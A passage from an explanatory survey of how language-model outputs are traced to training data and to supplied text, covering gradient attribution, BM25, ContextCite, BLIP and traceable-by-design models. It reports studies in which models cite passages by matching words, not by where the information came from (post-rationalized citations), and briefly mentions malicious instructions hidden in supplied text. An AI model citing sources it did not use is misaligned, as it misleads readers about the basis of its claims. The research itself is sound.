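An ordinary text search is often better than gradient methods at finding documents that state a fact. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't already know, then tried to find the sentences that had taught it each fact. BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the model, beat a gradient method called TracIn. BM25 ranks documents by how often they contain the words of a query, and gives rare words more weight.

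Chang and colleagues separated two questions that this comparison had mixed. They searched for the sources of 5,415 facts and checked whether the top results for each fact stated it. Then they trained the model for one more step on each result and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that raised this probability.

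A passage can influence a model's answer without supporting it. One of their test sentences was "Carleton College is located in the following country", which the model should complete with "USA". An article about other American colleges might make "USA" more likely without mentioning Carleton. Many of the influential passages did state the fact, but others reinforced general expectations about names, common answers or the type of relation. Such passages could train the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues described, which raise the scores of many countries whatever the subject is.

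The two kinds of result became more alike as models grew and trained on more text. But gradient methods aren't always better at finding influential passages. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the extra-training test on a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. Training on BM25's top ten results changed the probability of the model's sentence by 57%, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's results and 8.8% for random ones. However, the paper counted both increases and decreases in probability, traced whole sentences written by the model, and left out TrackStar's adjustment for shared patterns.

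Their own method reverses the calculation. It trains one copy of the model towards the answer and another away from it, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two. Its top ten results changed the probability by 78%. As a check, they retrained a second model, which had been trained on literature, without the passages the method selected. This raised the loss more than removing passages chosen by other methods, but they tested only four outputs.

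### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters to compare factual questions with questions that require reasoning. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases, according to Sindlinger and colleagues.

For reasoning questions, such as calculating a slope, the answer almost never appeared in the influential documents. These documents tended to show how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or code, and the same ones often influenced many questions of that type. Factual questions shared fewer influential documents. Looking for the document that taught a model about warfarin and ibuprofen may therefore make more sense than looking for the source of a particular dose calculation.

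### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows for certain which documents in real training data taught a model a fact, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, in which they taught Qwen3.5-4B facts they had invented.

In the first task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same made-up value for any number entered. For example, *f2* always returns *v2*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents about each function in seven styles, such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The model trained on these documents then completed sentences such as "The output of f2(67) is". No training document about these functions used that wording or any input from 1 to 100, so the model couldn't copy the answer from a matching sentence. Its accuracy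 was 89% when each fact had one document and 100% when each had five or more.

They then varied the number of documents per fact and measured recall. If 50 documents teach a fact, recall is the share of those 50 that appear in a method's top 50 results. A random ranking would score 0.02. These are the results for 50 facts:

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK (4,000 numbers per gradient) | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
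| TRAK (126,976 numbers per gradient) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar (simplified) | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 at its usual level of compression. With less compression it fell only to about 0.5, so much of the drop comes from compressing the gradients into too few numbers. The training schedule may also have contributed. The researchers kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model trained on each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only four times when each fact had 50.

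Next, they added distractors such as "The output of g2(31) is v2", which match the question's wording and answer but concern a different function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero at both levels of compression, and EK-FAC's fell to between 0.01 and 0.18. BM25 still scored at least 0.89.

The second task used invented rules for sorting objects. One rule sends a suitcase to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. EK-FAC, the best gradient method, had an average recall of only 0.19, while BM25 again scored 1.00.

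BM25 did so well partly because each function has a unique name and each rule has its own set of words. In real training data, a search for "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" would return a huge number of documents, and BM25 scores wouldn't show which of them had affected the model. But the benchmark did contain words that identify the right documents, and the gradient methods mostly failed to detect those words.

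### Why confident tokens disappear

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. Developers normally train models with cross-entropy, which is −log *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. As *p* rises, this loss falls at a rate of 1/*p*. An alternative, the negative log-odds, is −log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which falls at a rate of 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing one rate by the other gives:

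*cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient*

The factor is 0.01 for a token the model gives a probability of 0.99, and 0.5 for a token it gives a probability of 0.5. With cross-entropy, the first token therefore counts one-fiftieth as much as the second if their log-odds gradients are the same size.

This makes sense in training, because a model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts well. It causes trouble in tracing because a model that has learned a fact often predicts the tokens expressing it confidently. One sorting document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 with cross-entropy, which scored the names of objects highest, but 12th with log-odds, which scored the words for the outcome highest.

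Averaging makes the problem worse. The benchmark's documents are about 240 tokens long, but only a few of them express the fact. If five tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the document averages only about 0.2, and another document with small random scores could easily average more.

Yu and colleagues therefore made two changes. They calculated gradients with log-odds, and they averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They show the effect for the simplest method, which compares gradients without using a Hessian, on the functions task with distractors and 50 documents per fact:

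| | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. But standard TRAK, which doesn't score tokens separately, stayed at 0.07 with 50 documents per fact. The sorting rules also remained difficult, with EK-FAC reaching an average recall of only 0.55.

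High recall shows that a method finds the documents containing a fact, but not that those documents caused the answer. Yu and colleagues tested whether they did, on an older set of real facts, by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. Using log-odds increased the largest drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and using both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The log-odds change therefore helps find documents that affect the answer. Choosing the top tokens made little difference here, and it is unclear how many tokens to keep when the right documents are unknown.

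These methods are also slow. Running EK-FAC and two simpler methods on 5,000 short documents took 39 hours on one A100 chip, whereas BM25 took about six seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Matching exact text

OLMoTrace, a tool for the OLMo family of open models, traces answers to training documents without using gradients. It looks for passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the user training documents that contain them. A prebuilt index lets it search trillions of tokens within seconds. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes it as retrieving training evidence at web scale.

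A match shows that the training data contained the same words, but not that those words caused the answer. If a model writes "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin", OLMoTrace might show a pharmacy's web page with that phrase, but the model might have given the same warning without that page. The tool would also miss a textbook that taught the model the same fact in different words. It is most useful for checking whether a model has reproduced a distinctive passage.

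Searching by meaning instead of exact wording would find the textbook, but it can also return documents that match a question's topic without containing the facts needed to answer it. *DataDignity* (2026) includes such documents to test for this error.

### Removing the sentences that state a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on GPT-2-type models they had trained from scratch. They trained one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that name was very common.

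The second model missed only 261 of the facts that the first got right, and it correctly answered some questions that the first got wrong. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw could make "Warsaw" a less likely answer to a question about the capital of the Czech Republic, so that the model answers "Prague" instead. So removing a document can change an answer even if the document is unrelated to the fact in question.

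For those 261 facts, the removed sentences evidently mattered, so a good method should rank them highly. For each fact, the researchers added the removed sentences to a sample of 5 million others and ranked them all by their influence on a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", minus their influence on a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". With the best method, 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. On a different collection of text, where only 52 facts qualified, 35% did.

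These results are far better than chance, but most of the top sentences didn't mention both parts of the fact. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, 66% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one part. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text more weight.

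Sentences that mention only Paris may contribute to a correct answer by helping a model learn that Paris is a likely answer to questions about cities, so they aren't necessarily mistakes. To test this, researchers would have to remove those sentences separately and retrain. The models were also small, and each result comes from a single training run, even though influence estimates are sensitive to random differences between runs.

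### When no single source matters

Better estimates won't help if removing any single document would leave the answer unchanged. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied this problem in image-generating models, using a design that let them measure a removal's effect without retraining.

One study trained many small models on overlapping parts of a set of images and averaged their predictions to generate a picture. To remove an artist, it dropped every model that had seen that artist's work and generated the picture again from the same random starting point. It assigned the images so that every other artist's work had been used to train at least one of the remaining models. It repeated this for each artist and recorded the largest change in the picture.

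The largest change in a generated image after removing training data shrank as the training sets grew from 256 to 162,770 images. This was true for removing single images, all images of one person or all the work of one artist. It was also true when the proportion of data removed stayed the same, so the smaller share that one image makes up in a larger set doesn't fully explain the result. In a test with simple black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever training image was removed.

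Resemblance was also a poor guide to influence. The closest match to one generated picture was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work hardly changed the picture.

Dai and Gifford think this happens because large training sets repeat the same information many times. If so, they argue, the effect should also occur in other kinds of models, but they didn't test language models. Common facts, such as the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen, seem likely to show it. A fact that appears in only one document could still be traceable, since even large image models reproduce a training image almost exactly around one time in a million.

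This is overdetermination again, where each of several sources would have been enough. In the study, no single artist was necessary for a picture, but the artists as a group obviously were. For a common fact, it therefore makes more sense to ask which group of documents taught it. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark does this by counting all 50 documents about a function as correct. Deciding which documents belong in the group is harder with real data, as with the sentences that mention only Paris.

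### Who can run these methods?

To calculate influence, an analyst needs the model's weights and its training documents. Users of most commercial models have neither. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders could work around missing weights by training a substitute model on the same data. This worked fairly well when the substitute had the same type of architecture as the original, even if the two differed in size. It failed when the architecture was different, even if the researchers trained the substitute to imitate the original's outputs.

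All of these tests relied on the assumption that the outsider had the full training data. Without it, there are no documents to rank, and Zhang and colleagues say that the task largely breaks down. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but nobody can calculate a document's gradient from a summary. An outsider who suspects that a model was trained on a particular document can try a membership inference attack, which estimates whether the document was in the training data but doesn't show whether it affected a given answer.

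Developers have the training data and weights that these methods need, and the amount of computation required is falling. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several of the methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200 chips, although each run covered only 512 short training passages. A hospital that uses a commercial model can search the web for pages that support the model's advice about ibuprofen, but it can't find out which pages the model learned it from unless the developer investigates or releases the data and weights.

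## Do citations show which supplied text the model used?

Users can choose what text to give a model with each question, even without access to its training data. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does this with a search program, which finds passages related to the question in a collection of documents, such as drug leaflets or court judgments, and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer, usually with a numbered citation after each claim. Other systems write the answer first and look for matching documents afterwards, so their citations can't show what the model used.

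### Three properties of a citation

A reader may want to know three things about a citation:

- Does the source exist? Models without a search tool sometimes invent titles and authors, but a reader can find this out by looking for the source.
- Does the source support the claim? A reader can check this too, and so can a second model trained to judge whether one text implies another.
- Did the model use the source to produce the claim? Reading the source doesn't answer this.

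A citation can have the first two properties without the third, as when a model answers from what it learned in training and then cites a passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls this post-rationalization. To detect it, researchers have to change the supplied text and check whether the model's output changes.

### Removing sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ignore the citations a model writes and measure which sentences affected its answer. Their method works like this:

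1. Split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, with each sentence having a 50% chance of removal, and calculate the probability that the model now gives to its original answer.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Convert the probabilities to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and find the weights that best fit this formula:

*log-odds of the answer ≈ baseline + sum of the weights of the sentences kept*

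Each sentence's weight is its score. Suppose the patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, and the prompt contains four sentences:

- A: "Warfarin slows clotting."
- B: "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin."
- C: "Store the tablets below 25°C."
- D: "NSAIDs raise the risk of bleeding."

The model advises against ibuprofen. If deleting A or C makes no difference, the results might look like this:

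| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| B and D | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| B only | 92.4% | 2.5 |
| D only | 73.1% | 1.0 |
| Neither | 37.8% | −0.5 |

The baseline is −0.5, and the weights are 3.0 for B, 1.5 for D and zero for A and C. The example also shows why the method uses log-odds. Deleting D lowers the probability by 6 points if B is present and by 35 points if B is absent, but it lowers the log-odds by 1.5 in both cases, so a simple sum of the baseline and weights fits the log-odds.

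Deleting sentences in random combinations also helps with overdetermination. Suppose B and D were copies of the same warning, and the log-odds stayed at 4.0 as long as either remained. If we deleted one sentence at a time, neither would appear to matter. Random deletion sometimes removes both, so an ordinary fit would give each a weight of 2.25.

However, the method can't detect a second copy of the information in the model's weights. If the model had also memorised the warning, every score would be low, even if it had read the answer from sentence B.

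Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a fitting method that sets most weights to exactly zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a text of 98 sentences. They tested Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on two sets of questions and a set of news articles to summarise. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally reduced the answer's probability at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods. Choosing sentences by the model's attention to them worked almost as well in Llama but poorly in Phi-3-mini.

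The scores can also reveal a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting text would miss. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the supplied text, ContextCite ranked them the most influential part over 95% of the time. Testing a smaller model in place of the original would take less computation, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that the scores then match the original model less closely.

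### Finding a passage that reproduces the answer

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer. BLIP, a method by Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, can work from the answers alone. One of its intended uses is helping journalists who extract the names of officers from police reports and have to check each name against dozens of pages. BLIP looks for a short passage that leads the same model to the same answer:

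1. Split the document into 20 blocks and rank them by how closely they match the question and answer.
2. Give the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until it reproduces its original answer. If this takes more than about eight blocks, switch to a faster search.
3. Delete sentences from these blocks as long as the answer stays the same.

The remaining passage is minimal, meaning that deleting any one sentence would change the answer.

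Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on seven datasets. Five had 500 questions each, about scientific papers (Qasper), Wikipedia articles (NL_DEV and HotpotQA), contracts (CUAD) and medical research (PubMedQA). The other two, Movie and Restaurant, had 100 questions each about data tables. On the five text datasets, the passages BLIP found averaged 3% to 11% of the document's length, and finding one cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question.

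BLIP's reported accuracy is over 30% higher than that of the best alternative that gives passages of similar length, which was asking GPT-4o to list the sentences behind the answer. Accuracy here means only that the passage reproduces the answer. BLIP scores 100% by design because it rejects any passage that fails this test, while GPT-4o's lists passed 65% to 79% of the time.

The table questions are a better test because the researchers knew which rows contained the evidence. BLIP's selections always included those rows and matched them exactly in 96% to 100% of cases. In a small study, eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity.

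But a passage can lead the model to an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when a paper came out. The paper's reference list might give the same year for a different paper, and that entry alone could lead the model to the right answer. Similarly, if the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the minimal passage that leads the model to the answer could be just the number 3.

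A passage that supports the answer may still not be the one the model used, because BLIP tests it in a separate run without the rest of the document. If an officer's name appears in three reports, the model might give the same answer from any one of them, though it may originally have used all three. If the model learned the answer in training, it could even reproduce it from an empty passage.

### Citations that follow the wording

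*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* tests the citations that models write themselves, which ContextCite and BLIP don't do. It uses Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained for RAG. The researchers took a short phrase from a cited answer, usually two to four words, and added it to a different passage. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase. If it did, they took this as a sign that the model chooses citations by matching words and not by where it got the information.

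The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when that passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized, but that figure comes from one test with altered passages and is not the rate in normal use. These rates exclude answers in which the phrase didn't reappear.

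Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and compared the results with and without the added words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

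For relevant but uncited passages, this happened with 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on other web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and ways of counting, so the difference doesn't show that Qwen cites more faithfully.

When the researchers added words to a passage that the model had already cited for another claim, the model cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of its new answers. Without the added words, the figure was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages the model already cited. Without this comparison, the 79% to 90% figure would have looked like strong evidence of word matching.

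Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web-based dataset. The rewards didn't depend on the citations, so an agent could cite the wrong passage and still get the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan gave every agent the same five passages, so the results might differ when agents do their own searches.

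These experiments show that wording affects which passage a model cites, but they don't show that the model answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since their prompt told the model to use only the supplied passages and the altered passage contained words from the answer. The model might also have used the Ledger article in both runs and cited the wrong passage only in the second.

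A more direct test is to change the fact in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. If the article named a different actor but the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article, the citation would be wrong.

### Inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to study how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to cite. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied a short document that either contained the answer or stated an unrelated fact. They then copied internal values between the two runs and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or end the sentence.

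The model seems to mark "Uganda" in the question as a name it has already seen in the document. The question was identical in both runs, but patching the vector at this word could restore or remove the citation. The vector for the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important. Making the components involved in citing 20% stronger restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

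This suggests that the model may cite a document because the names match, through a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer. But van Dort and Heuss didn't map how the model produces the answer, so they couldn't measure how much the two processes overlap. They also mapped the citing process in only one model, with one short document at a time.

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, studied the answers themselves, mainly in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They needed examples with a known source for the answer. In a passage about the Space Needle, they changed "Seattle" to "New York", so a model that answered "New York" must have used the passage. To get answers from memory, they replaced "Seattle" with a dash. They then disrupted parts of each model to find the ones that mattered most for each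 kind of answer.

About 10 attention heads accounted for most of the effect when the answer came from the passage. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads and more heavily on MLPs, which fits the evidence that MLPs help retrieve facts. The parts that mattered most for the two kinds of answer overlapped little. When the researchers strengthened attention to where the answer should be in the passage, the models switched from memory to the passage in 92% of cases.

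They also found an attention head that focuses sharply on the words in the passage that contain the answer. Using this head to identify the source sentence worked better than asking the model for its source or choosing the sentence most similar to the answer. But the head focused on the same place even when the model answered from memory, so it can locate an answer in the passage but can't show whether the model used it.

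The difference between the two sets of components might help show which source a model used. But the researchers identified them from passages that contained a false answer or no answer. For citations, the more important case is a passage that agrees with the model's memory, and both sets might then contribute. Individual heads may not have fixed roles either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which heads that favoured the supplied text and heads that favoured memory could switch roles after a slight change in how strongly the text and memory conflicted.

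### When the text and memory disagree

If a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the answer usually shows whether the model followed the passage or its training. Early studies found that models often kept their memorised answer; *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues with this result. Newer models seem much more likely to follow the text, at least in simple cases. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single supplied source 94% to 100% of the time, and how certain they were of their own answer made little difference. But the prompts didn't explicitly cue the memorised answer, and a model that has just recalled it might behave differently.

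How a passage presents a fact can also affect whether a model uses it. The same paper cites experiments by Du and colleagues in which models were more likely to follow assertive statements. But Hagström and colleagues found almost no such relationship in real documents, so results from invented passages may not apply to the leaflets and judgments that a RAG system retrieves.

The type of fact seems to matter more consistently. Augenstein reports that supplied text was least likely to change a model's answer when the fact was one that changes over time or that people dispute. The type of fact predicted whether the answer would change better than how well known the fact was. This is unfortunate for RAG, because an up-to-date document is most useful when the fact has changed since training. A model might update its answer to match a new document about an obscure but stable fact, yet keep its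 old answer when given a revised drug guideline.

When a model ignores the supplied text, the cause may be either attention or the MLPs. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes work by Sun and colleagues in which some attention heads failed to retain the information they had copied from the text, while MLPs overwrote it with memorised knowledge. The model might still cite the text after losing this information if it chooses citations by matching names.

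### Reports written by several agents

Deep research systems add more steps between a source and a claim. They search the web repeatedly and often divide the work between several AI agents, so one may summarise a page and another may write the report from many such summaries. A citation can get lost or attached to the wrong claim at any step. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checked each agent's output in three open-source systems and found that most agents made many mistakes, the exceptions being those that summarised a single document.

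A report can mislead readers through its choice of sources, even if every citation supports its claim and the system used every source it cited. For example, a report on a drug's safety might accurately cite five studies that found no harm but omit ten that found harm, because the search never reached them. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes a correction for this bias. On questions from systematic reviews, the corrected estimate of the evidence's direction was 9.2% closer to the average of all available documents than a simple average of the documents the system had read.

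## Can a model be built so that its sources are traceable?

The methods described so far are all attempts to recover sources from models that keep no record of them. Some researchers have instead changed how they build or train models, by moving facts into a database outside the weights, teaching a model to name the document a fact came from, or making a model compute its output from labelled concepts.

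### Looking facts up

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, describe an early design from 2020, the nearest-neighbour language model. It has a store of example texts and the word that follows each one. To predict the next word, it finds the examples most similar to the current text and mixes their next words with its own prediction:

*final probability = w × probability from similar examples + (1 − w) × model's own probability*

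Suppose *w* is 0.25 and the next word is "bleeding". If the examples give it a probability of 80% and the model gives it 40%, the final probability is 50%. Of this, 20 points come from examples we can identify and 30 come from the weights, because the model still memorises facts in training.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to stop the model from memorising specific facts in the first place. They trained models on Wikipedia like this:

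1. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest.
2. Each fact went into a database as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, August 15th, 1769. The database contained 54.6 million facts.
3. The researchers inserted a database lookup into the training text before each fact.
4. They left the looked-up values out of the loss:

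*loss = sum of −log(probability) over all tokens except looked-up values*

Training therefore rewards the model for looking up Napoleon's birth date at the right moment, but not for memorizing it. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest match in the database and pastes the matching entry's value into the text. General knowledge, such as the fact that people have mothers and birth dates, is meant to stay in the weights.

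The 382-million-parameter model wrote biographies in which a trusted source supported 31.9% of the statements, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger, scored 34.0%. The lookups didn't reduce general language understanding. A similar model with lookups did better than ordinary retrieval on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%) but worse at completing single facts (58.7% against 75.8%). This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the retrieval system's baseline scores match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which learned from different text.

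Many facts don't fit the format of entity, relation and value. The warning about ibuprofen, for example, applies only to some patients. Feldman and colleagues therefore let the database hold any short piece of text, with a link to the document it came from. Their model outputs a marker that means "a fact goes here" instead of writing a query, and a program uses the model's internal vector at that point to search the database. To make these vectors useful for searching, the researchers paired each fact with a question it answers, and trained the model to give the two similar vectors.

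They tested models with 135 and 360 million parameters. These are the scores, in per cent, for the larger size after training on 90 billion tokens of web text:

| | Ordinary model | Model with lookups | Same model, lookups disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (includes many obscure subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
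| T-REx (completing a factual sentence) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (supported statements in biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The model scores close to GPT-4o-mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA, but it looks the answers up, and the benchmark is meant to measure what models remember.

The last column shows how much the model can still do from its weights alone. On TriviaQA it scores half as much as the ordinary model, so the training kept many facts out of the weights. But it does almost as well as the ordinary model on PopQA and writes more accurate biographies. Some of these answers may be guesses, such as naming a common occupation. The model could also have learned facts that the automatic marking missed.

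### What a lookup shows

A program copies the words that come from the database into the answer, so the trace for those words is causal by design. If someone changes the entry, those words change too. This also helps with overdetermination, because although fifty leaflets might contain the same warning, the program copies it from one entry and can log which one.

The rest of the answer can't be traced this way. Suppose the model writes that patients on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen and take paracetamol instead. If it looked up "ibuprofen" but not "paracetamol", only the first half of the advice has a known source. The weights also determine what the model searches for, and it can retrieve the wrong entry, which caused most of its errors on PopQA. It also sometimes fails to look up a fact it needs, and making it do a lookup before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

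Deleting a fact from the database is much easier than removing it with the editing methods described earlier. Both teams used TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget a set of invented facts. After they deleted the relevant database entries, a statistical test could no longer distinguish the model from one that had never learned those facts. The model's other abilities were unaffected, whereas a method that retrains the weights damaged them.

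Real facts would be harder to delete. Feldman and colleagues' largest database has 2.2 billion entries, so a common warning probably appears in many of them, and someone would have to delete every copy. Some facts may also remain in the model's weights. Changing an entry doesn't update related entries, so if someone gives Prince a new sibling in the database, the entry for that sibling's family stays the same.

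### Learning the source with the fact

Khalifa and colleagues kept the facts in the model's weights but trained it to identify the document each fact came from. They generated 100,000 short documents about fictional people and gave each a code made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents with their codes.

In a second stage, the model practised answering questions and giving the code of the supporting document. This stage used only half of the documents. The test questions came from the other half, so the model had seen those documents and their codes but had never practised citing them.

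When the code appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite documents it had not practised citing. When the code appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document first for 47.3% of those answers, so it got both right about 42% of the time. With random eight-digit codes, which give no hint about the content, the 47.3% fell to 39.8%.

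Repeating the codes increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another version added less text by putting the code only at the end of each document, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the code. This harmed prediction less but made answers longer. Both versions also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Repeating the facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

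The code is a second fact that the model recalls after giving its answer. More than half of the correct answers came with the wrong code, so the model can answer correctly without recalling the source. A correct code identifies the document the model learned the fact from, but only because each fact appeared in a single document. If thousands of web pages contained the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen, the model might name one that states the warning but had little influence on the answer.

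### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. According to the company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. In June, the company launched Clarity, a platform that runs a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Clarity is a research preview, available by invitation (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

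The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026), shows that the three kinds of trace work in very different ways.

The link to concepts is the most direct. Before computing its output, Steerling rebuilds the final layer's vector from 33,732 labelled concepts, about 101,000 concepts that it discovered during training, and a remainder for whatever they don't capture. Each token's score is then an exact sum:

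*score = contributions of labelled concepts + contributions of discovered concepts + remainder*

If "no" has a score of 10, for example, 4 points might come from labelled concepts, 5 from discovered concepts, which have no label fixed in advance, and 1 from the remainder. At most 160 concepts contribute to each token. In the instruction-tuned model, labelled and discovered concepts together account for 89% of the scores on average, measured by absolute value. When the researchers tried removing the remainder, the model lost too much ability, so they put it back.

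These concepts are mostly topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine or state elections, rather than facts. A high contribution from a concept like "drug interactions" wouldn't show whether the model had combined two facts about warfarin and ibuprofen or recalled a memorised warning. The model also computes the sum only after its final layer. Its layers still store facts in their weights, as any other model's do, and the sum doesn't show how those layers activated the concept.

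An analyst can use the way Steerling was trained to estimate which words in the prompt mattered to an answer. Steerling is a diffusion model, which means that it fills in hidden tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing from left to right. During training, a mask token regularly replaced parts of the text, so the model learned to treat the mask as missing information. To estimate a prompt word's influence, the analyst gradually changes the word's vector from the mask to its real value and adds up how strongly the answer's score responds. This avoids giving the model an input unlike anything it saw in training.

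The link to training data is only a search for similar text. A separate model turned about 11 billion training passages into vectors. To find sources for an answer, a small network converts Steerling's internal vector into the same form, and a search program returns the closest passages. Madsen and colleagues state that they "do not claim training influence". The same search would also return passages for a sentence written by a pharmacist instead of Steerling. In a test of 1,000 passages, the search found the passage itself among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. That shows the index works, but not that it finds the passages that taught the model a fact.

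*Prototype Language Models* describes an attempt to build this link into the model. Its models, with up to 1.6 billion parameters, make predictions by combining learned patterns called prototypes. The main experiments used 8,192 prototypes, with up to 256 active at a time. Madsen and colleagues explain that each prototype corresponds to a group of similar training examples. Removing any single example from a group might therefore leave the prediction unchanged, even though the prototype affects it.

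### What Steerling's design costs

On seven benchmarks, Steerling's base model averaged 51.6%, above Llama 2 7B (48.2%) but below Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The instruction-tuned version averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while Llama 3 8B scored 55.4%. Madsen and colleagues point out that the comparison models used 2 to 16 times more computation in training. Those models also learned from different data, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

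The team made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without concepts on the same data. Across a thousandfold range of computation, the models with concepts performed slightly worse, and the gap didn't seem to grow with scale. This is encouraging, but applying it to models larger than Steerling is an extrapolation.

### Do the concepts control the answer?

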